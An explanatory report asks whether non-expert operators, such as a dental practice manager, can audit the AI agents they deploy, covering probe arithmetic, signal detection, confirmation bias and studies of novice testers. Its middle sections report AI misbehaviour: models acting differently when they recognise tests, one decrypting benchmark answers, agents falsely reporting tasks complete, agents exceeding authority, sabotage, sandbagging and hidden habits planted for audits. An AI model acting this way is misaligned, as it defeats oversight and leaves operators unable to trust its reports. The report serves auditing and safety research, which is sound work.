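# Can Non-Expert Operators Audit the AI Agents They Deploy?

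## What does it mean for a non-expert to audit an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks by taking actions such as looking things up, filling in forms, sending emails or changing entries in a database. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and do routine office work, and many of these businesses employ nobody who has studied machine learning. Someone there still has to judge whether the agent is fit for public use and whether it keeps working properly afterwards. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that industry guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to "audit" and "double-check" what AI systems do, but that users have almost no means of doing so.

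### The agent, the operator and the patient

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The definitions do share a common core. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes a language model paired with tools, which are functions that fetch information (reading an email) or change something (making a bank transfer). A control program runs the two in a loop. At each turn it gives the model the task and the history of earlier tool calls and their results, and the model returns either the next tool call or a signal that the task is finished. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "agent" for the whole assembly, including the model. Anyone checking an agent needs to consider all of these parts, because a fault can be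 in the model, the written instructions, a tool or the permissions that limit what the tool may touch.

A dental practice might buy an AI agent that answers patients' messages and books appointments. Kennedy's *ViveoAI tackles health's missed-call problem* profiles a Northern Irish company that already sells AI receptionists to practices in Ireland and the UK. If a patient writes at nine in the evening that a filling has come out, the agent reads the calendar, finds a free half-hour with a suitable dentist, enters the booking and sends a confirmation. A simple chatbot would only have replied, but the agent also changes the calendar, so a mistake can bring a patient in at the wrong time or delete someone else's appointment.

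Several parties are involved in that booking. A developer trained the language model, a vendor built the receptionist product on top of it, the practice chose to switch the product on, and patients, the end users, talk to it. IMDA calls a party in the practice's position a "deployer". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses slightly different terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, defines operators as companies and individuals who access the model through its programming interface, typically to build products. Read strictly, that definition makes the vendor the operator and the practice its customer.

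The word "operator" still suits the dental practice, because the practice decides what job the agent does and for whom, and its staff are often not watching when a conversation takes place. Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency. The owner gives the daily instructions, but the agency's rules of conduct come first. A non-expert operator is a person or organisation that deploys an agent but has no training in machine learning, though it often has a good deal of expertise in its own field. At the dental practice, this is the practice manager. An operator can also be an end user, as when the manager asks the agent for a list of tomorrow's cancellations.

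### What counts as an audit

Specialists use "audit" in a demanding sense. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines AI auditing as quantifying how well an agent would perform under the conditions of its intended use. In *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on security testing, the auditor is typically a maintainer or in-house security engineer with access to the source code, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings.

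The practice manager has almost none of this. She has a chat window, a settings page, the calendar and whatever records the vendor chooses to supply. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be difficult to observe and control. She does know the practice, including which dentist does extractions and how long a root canal takes. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the people who oversee AI systems are typically either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The manager is a domain expert when the agent books a check-up, but she is neither kind of expert when it answers a question about painkillers.

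A lay audit is a deliberate attempt by people without machine-learning training to find out whether a system behaves unsafely or wrongly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight does not happen incidentally and that an organisation has to assign it to somebody. A receptionist who happens to notice a double booking has helped the practice, but she has not audited the agent because she did not set out to check it.

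The attempt can come before the agent goes live, after it has done some work, or while it is working.

Before launch, the manager can pose as a patient and give the agent test messages, questions or tasks, each of which is a probe. Probing is the only one of these activities that can keep a bad agent from reaching any patients, but its coverage is limited. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most deployers.

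Once the agent is running, she can review its finished work, such as last week's bookings, the messages it sent, and perhaps a trace (the record of steps that some agents show their users). This lets her check real cases and find patterns that no single case would reveal, such as one dentist's appointments always running short. But the review happens after the patient has read the message. Also, if the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, February's bookings may be weak evidence about April's. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* warns that logs from one system can leave the evaluation of another arbitrarily uncertain when the two behave very differently.

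Or she can have the agent stop and ask for approval. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for irreversible steps such as deleting data, making payments or sending communications. A refusal prevents the harm outright, but somebody has to be available to answer. If all of a practice's evening bookings wait until morning for a human, the practice loses much of what it paid for.

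### Four steps from suspicion to decision

All these activities require someone to choose what to check, produce evidence that would reveal a fault, recognise what the evidence means, and act on it. Gaube and colleagues list similar preconditions for oversight: relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and have a way to intervene that is feasible in the circumstances. Their list starts with information that reaches the overseer, but a tester has to obtain that information and so must first choose what to look for.

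Suppose the dental agent treats every message as a routine booking, including messages that describe an emergency. The manager will not find this dangerous fault unless she thinks to check how the agent handles urgent cases. Many people would check for double bookings or rude replies first.

If she does think of it, she needs a diagnostic probe, one whose result would differ depending on whether the fault is there. The obvious question, what the agent does in an emergency, may not work, because the practice's emergency policy is in the agent's instructions and the agent may repeat it whether or not the fault is present. She could instead write as a patient might, mentioning a swollen cheek and some trouble swallowing and asking for a check-up next week, then check what the agent enters in the calendar.

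Suppose the agent books Thursday at 10:30 and adds a friendly note. The evidence is now on the screen. A manager focused on scheduling sees a free slot, a suitable dentist and a correctly spelled name, and approves the booking, while a dentist would see that the patient needs urgent care that day. At this point, both expertise and automation bias matter. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

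Acting on an audit's findings is a separate problem. The manager cannot retrain the model, but she may be able to rewrite the agent's instructions, restrict it to certain kinds of appointment, switch it off or complain to the vendor. Each option depends on her contract, her authority and her willingness to admit that the purchase was a mistake.

If she succeeded at each step 80% of the time, given success at the previous ones, she would complete all four and reach a decision about a fault only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The number of steps she must do herself depends on the activity. In probing, she does all four. In review, the evidence already exists and she chooses which records to read. With approval prompts, the software or its settings determine when a prompt appears and what it shows, so she only has to recognise a bad action and refuse it. A person can therefore be good at one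 activity and poor at another, and an experiment on approval prompts provides little evidence about whether the same people could have designed a useful test.

### Hits, false alarms and the person who flags everything

Judging an auditor requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the auditor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases the auditor flags.

Suppose the manager reads 100 of the agent's bookings, of which 10 are wrong. If she flags all 100, she catches all 10 errors, a hit rate of 100%, but she also flags all 90 sound bookings, a false alarm rate of 100%. Somebody must then recheck every booking, so her audit has saved no work. If she flags nothing, both rates are zero, yet she is right about 90 bookings in 100, which is why overall accuracy is a poor guide. A colleague who flags 17 bookings, 8 of them wrong and 9 of them sound, has a hit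 rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Roughly half of this colleague's flags are mistaken, but the practice has only 17 bookings to recheck and will correct most of the errors.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that check other models' work, uses signal detection theory to separate two things that a single accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well the checker tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the checker requires before rejecting something. The distinction comes from research on human observers and applies equally to the practice manager. A stern warning about AI errors might lead her to flag more of everything. Her hit rate and false alarm rate would both rise, but she might be no better at telling bad bookings from good ones. A study that reports only how many faults people caught cannot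 rule this out.

### When is an audit meaningful?

Even a good pair of rates does not show that the audit was worth doing, because the manager can always trust or reject the agent outright without an audit. An audit is meaningful if it changes the decision to deploy, restrict or withdraw the agent, and makes that decision more accurate than either of those options would be.

Medicine has a worked-out version of this test. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to judge a diagnostic test against two default strategies, treating every patient and treating none. The comparison needs an exchange rate between the two kinds of error. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer is in effect treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With *w* as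 the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss (here one ninth), the net benefit of a test is

net benefit = hit rate × share of faulty cases − false alarm rate × share of sound cases × *w*

Treating nobody scores zero. Treating everybody gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1, and its score follows from the same formula.

Suppose 100 dental practices are each about to launch a front-desk agent, and 20 of the agents have a serious fault. A practice that holds back a sound agent loses 1 unit in wasted money and missed calls. A practice that launches a faulty one loses 10 units, or only 3 if the agent does nothing riskier than give out opening hours. A quick audit catches 50% of the faulty agents and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, while a thorough audit catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%.

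| Policy | Faulty agents launched | Sound agents held back | Total cost if a launched fault costs 10 | Total cost if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every agent | 20 | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Reject every agent | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Quick audit | 10 | 8 | 108 | 38 |
| Thorough audit | 4 | 16 | 56 | 28 |

When faults do serious harm, the quick audit does worse than rejecting every agent unseen. (With *w* at one tenth, the audit scores 0.092 and rejecting every agent scores 0.12.) When faults do little harm, the same audit comfortably beats both defaults. So no fixed hit rate makes an audit good enough, because the rate needed depends on what the agent can do and how common serious faults are. The manager will rarely know how common they are. She also has to count her own time, which Vickers and colleagues would subtract from the benefit as "test harm".

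The table leaves out restricting the agent, which is often the sensible choice. A practice could let the agent give out opening hours and book check-ups while a person reads anything that mentions pain. But to restrict the agent this way, the manager has to know roughly where the fault lies. A manager who has only a vague feeling that something is off can either withdraw the agent or do nothing.

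### Who stands in for the operator

The best evidence would come from studies in which operators, such as practice managers and shop owners, audit agents they have bought and researchers already know where the faults are. Few such studies exist, and most of the evidence comes from substitutes that resemble operators only in some respects.

Crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, are the closest match in technical background. They can show what untrained people think to ask and what they notice. But they have usually never seen the system before, so they may lack an owner's local knowledge. They also will not have to face the patient if they get it wrong, so they may try less hard than an owner would.

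Programmers who supervise coding agents work under real conditions, with long traces, approval prompts and actions that have consequences. They can also read code, which the dental manager cannot. If they miss a harmful command, she is unlikely to catch it, but their successes are weaker evidence that she would succeed. Neither result settles how well she would check an agent's work on a calendar, where she is the expert.

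Like the dentist who reads the agent's reply about a swollen cheek, clinicians in experiments on AI advice know their field well and are used to taking errors seriously. In most of these experiments, however, the researcher picks the case, the AI system makes one recommendation, and the clinician only has to accept or overrule it. The results therefore provide evidence about whether expertise helps a person recognise a wrong answer, but very little about whether that person would have thought to ask the question.

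## How much can a short series of test conversations show?

A practice manager might test her booking agent before launch by sending it 20 messages in an hour and reading the replies. If all 20 go well, she has some reason to feel reassured. How much depends partly on arithmetic, which is the same for her as for a machine-learning engineer.

### The chance of seeing a fault

Let *p* be the share of requests that the agent gets wrong. A single probe misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the probes are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the odds for the next, then all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

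chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the dental agent mishandles 1 request in 200, so that *p* is 0.005. The chance that twenty probes will reveal the fault is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the manager needs *n* probes, where 0.995ⁿ = 0.05. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995, or about 598 probes, which would take 30 hours at three minutes each. Once live, an agent that answers 50 messages a day would make this mistake about once every four days.

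She can do much better by aiming her probes at a suspected weakness. Suppose the agent fails only on emergencies, which make up 1 message in 20, and mishandles 1 emergency in 10. Across all messages the failure rate is still 1 in 200. But if she writes all 20 probes as emergencies, *p* becomes 0.1 and she has an 88% chance of seeing a failure. To do this she has to suspect emergencies already, so a great deal depends on what novices think to ask.

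She also has to recognise a failure when it is on the screen. If she recognises only 40% of failures, the effective rate drops from 0.1 to 0.04, and her chance of finding the fault drops from 88% to about 56%. She would have to send 52 emergencies instead of 20 to get back to 88%.

| Number of probes | Any request (fails 1 time in 200) | Emergencies only (fails 1 time in 10) | Emergencies only, tester recognises 40% of failures |
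|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 41% | 18% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 88% | 56% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% | 98% |

After *n* probes with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small failure rate *p*. The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty clean probes therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%), and the manager would need 300 to lower that limit to 1%. If she recognises only 40% of failures, her 20 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about 35%.

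The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the mix of requests she sent. Twenty check-up bookings without an error don't show how often the agent would mishandle a request about a knocked-out tooth.

### When twenty probes count as four

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and ordinary testing habits violate that assumption. If a manager types all 20 probes into one conversation, they aren't independent, because the model receives the whole history at every turn and an early clarification can affect all its later answers. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, even tests in separate conversations may not be independent.

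Repeating situations can also make the test less informative. Suppose she thinks of four emergencies and words each five ways. If the fault depends only on the situation, not the wording, her 20 conversations amount to four probes, and her chance of finding the fault falls from 88% to 34%.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that small differences between situations, such as an ambiguous tool setting or a conflict between instructions, can flip an agent from asking for confirmation to carrying out an unsafe action. To measure how much the published safety tests for agents leave uncovered, the researchers had a language model write a short rule for each case in three test collections that would have prevented the failure. Agents given a compact set of these rules still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of newly generated scenarios, in which the users meant no harm.

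That percentage will not carry over to a current product, because the main experiments used small models from 2024 and another AI model judged what was unsafe. The types of failure are more likely to carry over. At a dental practice, the agent might find two patients with the same name and silently pick one, act on a detail that has gone out of date, or never check that the booking went through. A manager can set up tests for all of these, but 20 near-identical bookings would miss them.

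### What an agent says it would do

The quickest test is to ask the agent what it would do in a given situation, such as a patient reporting a swollen face. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent will act. They criticize research tests that describe a scenario to a language model in a few sentences and ask how it would act, often with a list of options to choose from.

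An agent differs in four ways from the same model answering a single question on its own. Its input is a mass of emails, calendar entries and files in which nobody has marked the important fact. Its output is a chain of tool calls, any of which may look harmless alone. It receives feedback after each step and adjusts. The surrounding software also prompts it to plan and gives it a memory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when running as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and the question open.

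The manager is better placed than the researchers they criticise, because she questions the finished agent, complete with its instructions and tools. But her question names the danger, which a real patient's message may not do. The agent's answer is also useful only if the model can predict its own behaviour and reports the prediction accurately. In at least one documented case, a model's behaviour did not match what it had said. Anthropic reports, in its assessment of several security incidents involving its models, that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business exercise after describing the practice as unethical.

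An agent can also be wrong about what it has already done. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes tests in February 2026 in which AI researchers probed live agents. Agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer contradicted them. In one type of case, an agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. A manager who wants to know whether an agent moved an appointment should therefore check the calendar, because the confirmation message comes from the system being tested.

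### When the agent recognises the test

An operator can stage a realistic situation instead of asking a model what it would do in one, but the model may still notice signs of a test and behave differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to detect tests increases predictably with model size across several model families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real-use prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost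 no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In an extreme case, described in Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model identified which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. The best available figures come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where 43% of test transcripts contained internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how those choices changed, or by how much.

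Others have tried to measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an exercise designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single exercise, and the author calls it tentative. Researchers using a different method found a smaller effect in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. When they suppressed its internal signals of test awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions, and deception changed little (Anthropic, *Alignment Risk Update*, 2026).

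A model also does not always behave better when it treats a situation as a test. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's investigators concluded that this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the task continue.

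None of these measurements involved a manager posing as a patient. Her messages may contain plenty of clues that they are a test, such as a patient called Test Test or five emergencies in ten minutes. How much this matters probably depends on the fault. An agent that gets the length of a root canal wrong will get it wrong for an invented patient too, whether or not it recognizes the test. Recognition is a bigger worry when she is checking for faults that may appear only when the agent doesn't seem to be under scrutiny, such as cutting corners or overstating what it has done. Using believable names and spreading the messages over a week would remove the most obvious clues, but she could not confirm that this had worked.

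### The agent after an update

Even a realistic and well-aimed set of test conversations shows only how the agent behaved on the day of the test. Its behavior may change later if the vendor replaces the model, the practice edits the instructions, or someone connects a new tool.

Behaviour can differ greatly between versions. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model committed a severely harmful act in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for two newer models. A tester who relied on the Mythos 5 result would have badly overestimated the risk from the newer models. Shapira and colleagues had a milder version of this problem during their study. An upgrade to the agent software on 10 February fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to run, so the researchers were testing a somewhat different system afterwards. Their agents could also rewrite their own instruction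 files, so their behaviour could change without an update.

The operator may not be able to tell that anything has changed. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who could not easily tell whether a more capable model or a less capable one was answering them under the same product name. A dental practice that has a vendor between it and the developer is further from the developer than those testers were.

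In the formula, *n* goes back to zero for any behaviour the change could affect. If the vendor updates the agent monthly, the manager who wanted 95% assurance against the 1-in-200 fault with unaimed probes needs another 30 hours of testing every month.

### How well do specialists do?

Expert teams have far more time and better tools than non-expert operators, and their results give a rough idea of what is achievable. Researchers usually plant a fault in a model and see whether a team or another AI system can find it. Results have ranged from complete success to worse than guessing, depending largely on how well the fault was hidden.

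Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report the clearest success. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher experienced in these audits sorted all five correctly within two hours. The researcher relied on about 2,100 test transcripts, which an automated auditor had already produced from about 700 different starting instructions. On its own, the auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging the scores hid the incriminating transcripts. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A lay user of the same tool would still have to recognise sabotage in a page of code.

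Audits are much less reliable when a model conceals its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), three or four specialists spent up to 160 person-hours examining five models. An opposing team had trained two of the models to perform below their true ability on certain tests, and had given the models distracting quirks such as frequent double negatives. The specialists caught one of the two but also flagged all three harmless models. They classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than the two they would have got right by flagging every model. With up to 80 further hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

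The nearest equivalent to the manager's chat window is an experiment with an automated investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden habits and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could only chat with each model and set its instructions. It identified the habit in 35.5% of runs, where a run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. Success depended heavily on how readily the habit appeared in conversation. The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which turn up in everyday replies. It also found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

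The most effective tool in the experiment, which used a second model to write a varied batch of prompts, raised the overall rate to 58.0%. It beat every tool that examined the target's internal workings. This fits the arithmetic, since varied prompts are more likely to reach the situation in which a fault appears. But the gain came mostly from models that had learned their habit from written descriptions, and it largely disappeared for the hardest targets. These percentages show how hard the task is, but they can't be used to predict how a person would score.

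Some faults never appear in single-session tests, however many a team runs. Anthropic has tested its auditing process on models with planted faults in four exercises, and the auditors succeeded in the first three. In the fourth, the model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and Anthropic reports that the audit missed this. Such a fault has a *p* of zero in single-session tests, so the chance of detecting it, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is zero for any *n*. A dental agent with a similar fault would go wrong only with returning patients whose details it had stored.

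Testing has also missed faults that nobody planted. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. Its testers had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

Most faults in a booking agent are easier to find than these, because nobody has trained the agent to hide them. *Agents of Chaos* describes a closer case, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server, file storage and control of their own computers. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and made destructive changes to their own systems. One disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret.

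Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They reasoned that a single concrete example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, while showing that a system is robust takes extensive evidence. They also gave the agents far more freedom than the software's own security advice recommends, so a commercial receptionist that can only read and edit a calendar should have fewer vulnerabilities. The two-week study is therefore little help in predicting how many faults a practice should expect to find. A single example is still useful to the manager. If one of her 20 messages produces a dangerous booking, she has learned that the agent can make one, although she still cannot say how often it would happen.

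## What do novices ask when they test an AI system?

A practice manager can aim her tests at emergencies only if she thinks of them. Psychologists studied how people choose tests long before AI agents existed, and their best-known experiment used only sets of three numbers.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each, and he told them whether each set obeyed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

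The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right the first time they announced a rule. Most of the others had settled on a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos, and kept trying sets that fitted it. One student tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. She heard "yes" each time and announced that the rule was adding two. But all her sets were also in increasing order, so the answer would have been "yes" whether or not she was right. She gave up after 45 minutes without finding the rule.

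A "yes" to a set such as 2, 4, 7 would have ruled out her idea. The six successful students tried many more sets of this kind. For each set that fitted the reasons they had written down, they tried an average of 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 among students whose first announcement was wrong. They also tried about eight sets before announcing anything, while the others tried fewer than four.

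Hearing that they were wrong helped many of the rest, and ten found the rule at their second announcement. But in more than half of cases, the first set a student tried after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected.

### A confirming probe and a diagnostic probe

Suppose the dental agent passes a message to staff only if it contains a word such as "emergency" or "urgent". The manager doesn't know this, and wants to check that the agent recognises emergencies. She writes, "This is an emergency, I've knocked out a tooth," and the agent replies that someone will ring her in the next few minutes.

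This is a confirming probe. The agent would give the same reply whether it understood the situation or only matched the word, so the manager has learned nothing about this fault. Suppose she instead writes as a parent, saying that her teenage son has fallen off his bike and she is holding his front tooth, and asks whether the practice has an appointment on Saturday. The faulty agent offers her 9:15 on Saturday, when it should alert someone at once because a dentist's chance of saving an adult tooth falls quickly once it is out.

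Some invented figures show how much more the second message is worth. Suppose the manager starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the agent has this fault. After the first probe her estimate should still be 20%, and it should still be 20% after 19 more like it. For the second probe, suppose a sound agent responds correctly 95% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. If the agent responds correctly, then by Bayes' theorem

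chance of the fault = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If it offers Saturday, the chance rises to about 82%. After one message, she has either largely ruled out this fault or found a strong reason to keep the agent away from patients.

Both messages describe a lost tooth, and the parent's message reveals the fault mainly because it leaves out the word "emergency". A manager who hasn't thought about how the agent sorts messages has no reason to leave the word out. She might even include it to be fair to the agent.

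### When positive tests are the right ones

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that people often should test cases where they expect a "yes", although Wason's result seems to suggest otherwise. They used the term "positive test strategy" for testing an idea by looking at cases where the property of interest is expected to occur. Both of the manager's messages are positive tests, because in each she sends an emergency and expects the agent to raise the alarm. A negative test would be to send a routine request and check that the agent does not raise the alarm. She could send many of those without learning that it misses emergencies.

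A positive test can expose a mistake only if the tester's idea includes cases that the true rule excludes. In Wason's task, the students' idea was too narrow. Any set of numbers going up in twos also goes up, so positive tests could never prove them wrong. The manager's idea is too broad. She believes the agent passes on all emergencies, but it passes on only some, so only a positive test can reveal her mistake.

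Wason's trap can also occur at a dental practice. The manager might believe that the agent gives out appointment details only when a patient supplies a name and date of birth, when in fact it requires only a name. If she poses as a patient and types both correctly, she will get the right answer every time. To find the fault, she has to make a request that should fail, by leaving out the date of birth.

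She can't know in advance which situation she is in. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are more likely to expose a mistake when the predicted event is rare and the tester's idea covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are emergencies. The agent raises the alarm 50 times, but 10 of those are for routine messages, so it misses 10 real emergencies. Testing a random emergency, the positive test here, has a 10 in 50 chance of exposing a mistake, or 20%. Testing a random routine message has a 10 in 950 chance, or about 1%. Under these conditions, if rare cases make up a share *p* of the total, a positive test is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as likely to expose a mistake, which here is 19 times. The harm from each error matters too, and a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary phone call.

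Wason designed the 2-4-6 task so that positive tests would mislead, so it does not prove that people are bad at testing in general. It does show how confident people can become from tests that could only have gone one way. Klayman and Ha also describe a variant in which the experimenters called sets that obeyed the rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants treated these as two rules to discover, ran positive tests on each, and succeeded much more often. Similarly, the manager could try to work out which kinds of message the agent handles badly, as well as which it handles well.

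### Ten people build a cooking chatbot

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of non-experts working with a language model. Ten people wrote plain-English instructions in a tool called BotDesigner to turn GPT-3, now long out of date, into a chatbot that taught cooking. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with co-author Qian Yang.

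BotDesigner included a way to test a chatbot systematically across different conversations, but the participants used it little or not at all. They chatted with the bot until something went wrong, changed the instructions and chatted again. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) call this "opportunistic exploration" in *ChainForge*, and distinguish it from limited evaluation and iterative refinement. Participants also generalised from single cases, taking one good reply as proof that a change had worked or one bad reply as proof that it never would. They treated the bot rather like a person, in that they were polite to it and reluctant to repeat an instruction, even after the researchers told them that repetition helped.

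In the interview, Yang warns against trusting ChatGPT's medical advice just because it has given three correct-sounding answers. Three good answers rule out only failure rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence.

Ten people is a small sample, and their job was to improve a chatbot, not to decide whether it was safe to use. GPT-3 itself probably caused some of their difficulties. Newer models follow instructions much more readily, but that doesn't give users any better reason to trust a single good reply.

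### Testing one's own chatbot

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a much larger study, analysed more than 17,000 messages to chatbots made by educators. The educators' situation was close to the practice manager's, because they released their chatbots to real users. Most of them did some testing, but for 61% of the tested bots, it all took place on a single day before release. Other builders explored their bots opportunistically (23%) or did not test them in any substantial way (16%).

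The researchers then compared the builders' tests with 902 conversations between end users and 36 released bots. Users tried to misuse 14 of the bots, but the builders had tested for misuse on only 7 of those. Users tried to get 8 bots to give away answers, and the builders had tested for this on only 2 of them. Such a request should fail, like the one without a date of birth, and builders who tested only the conversations they hoped for would not have sent it. Some faults, such as hidden messages and timeouts, had not appeared in the builders' tests.

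These were educational chatbots, so a bad reply did not change a calendar or send an email. The comparison shows which situations builders tried, but not how many builders would have recognized a bad reply. Even so, it is good evidence that people with real responsibility for a system still leave much of what their users will do out of their tests.

Studies of "vibe coding" suggest the same. Vibe coders make software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language, and judge the result mainly by running it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed 518 first-hand accounts from 101 non-academic sources and found that people commonly skipped testing, trusted the output uncritically or left the checking to the AI system. The 162 vibe coders, non-coders and novices surveyed in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) were broadly aware that AI-written code carries risks, but they lacked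 the ability to evaluate and debug it, which depended on experience. If that is right, a label reminding people that AI makes mistakes won't help them much, because they already know.

Novices may also leave out the easy questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that people who see a model write poems and answer intricate questions wrongly assume it won't get simple arithmetic wrong. A manager who has just read a tactful reply to a frightened patient may not think to check whether the agent can count five working days across a bank holiday. Researchers have tried teaching users where models tend to fail, but Stringham and colleagues report that this has not fully worked.

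Some informal testing is careful. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) documents users who try models on tasks from their own work, give them ambiguous requests, repeat a prompt to see whether the answer is stable, and reuse favourite test questions on each new model. All of these tests can be diagnostic, although people who describe their tests in public are probably keener testers than most.

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes an encouraging case in which a developer and a non-developer repeatedly tested an AI-built application. The non-developer did about 80% of the work. They found design mistakes and coding errors, even though the tool reported at every step that it had verified its code. So people without programming training can test methodically, at least when they have a procedure to follow and a developer to turn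 to.

### Planting the fault

None of these studies can show how often a person's checks would have caught a particular fault, because researchers would need to know where the fault is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work and recorded everything people did to check it.

They began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the agent had been doing well. One said that, as long as the result works, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". Another started checking carefully again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

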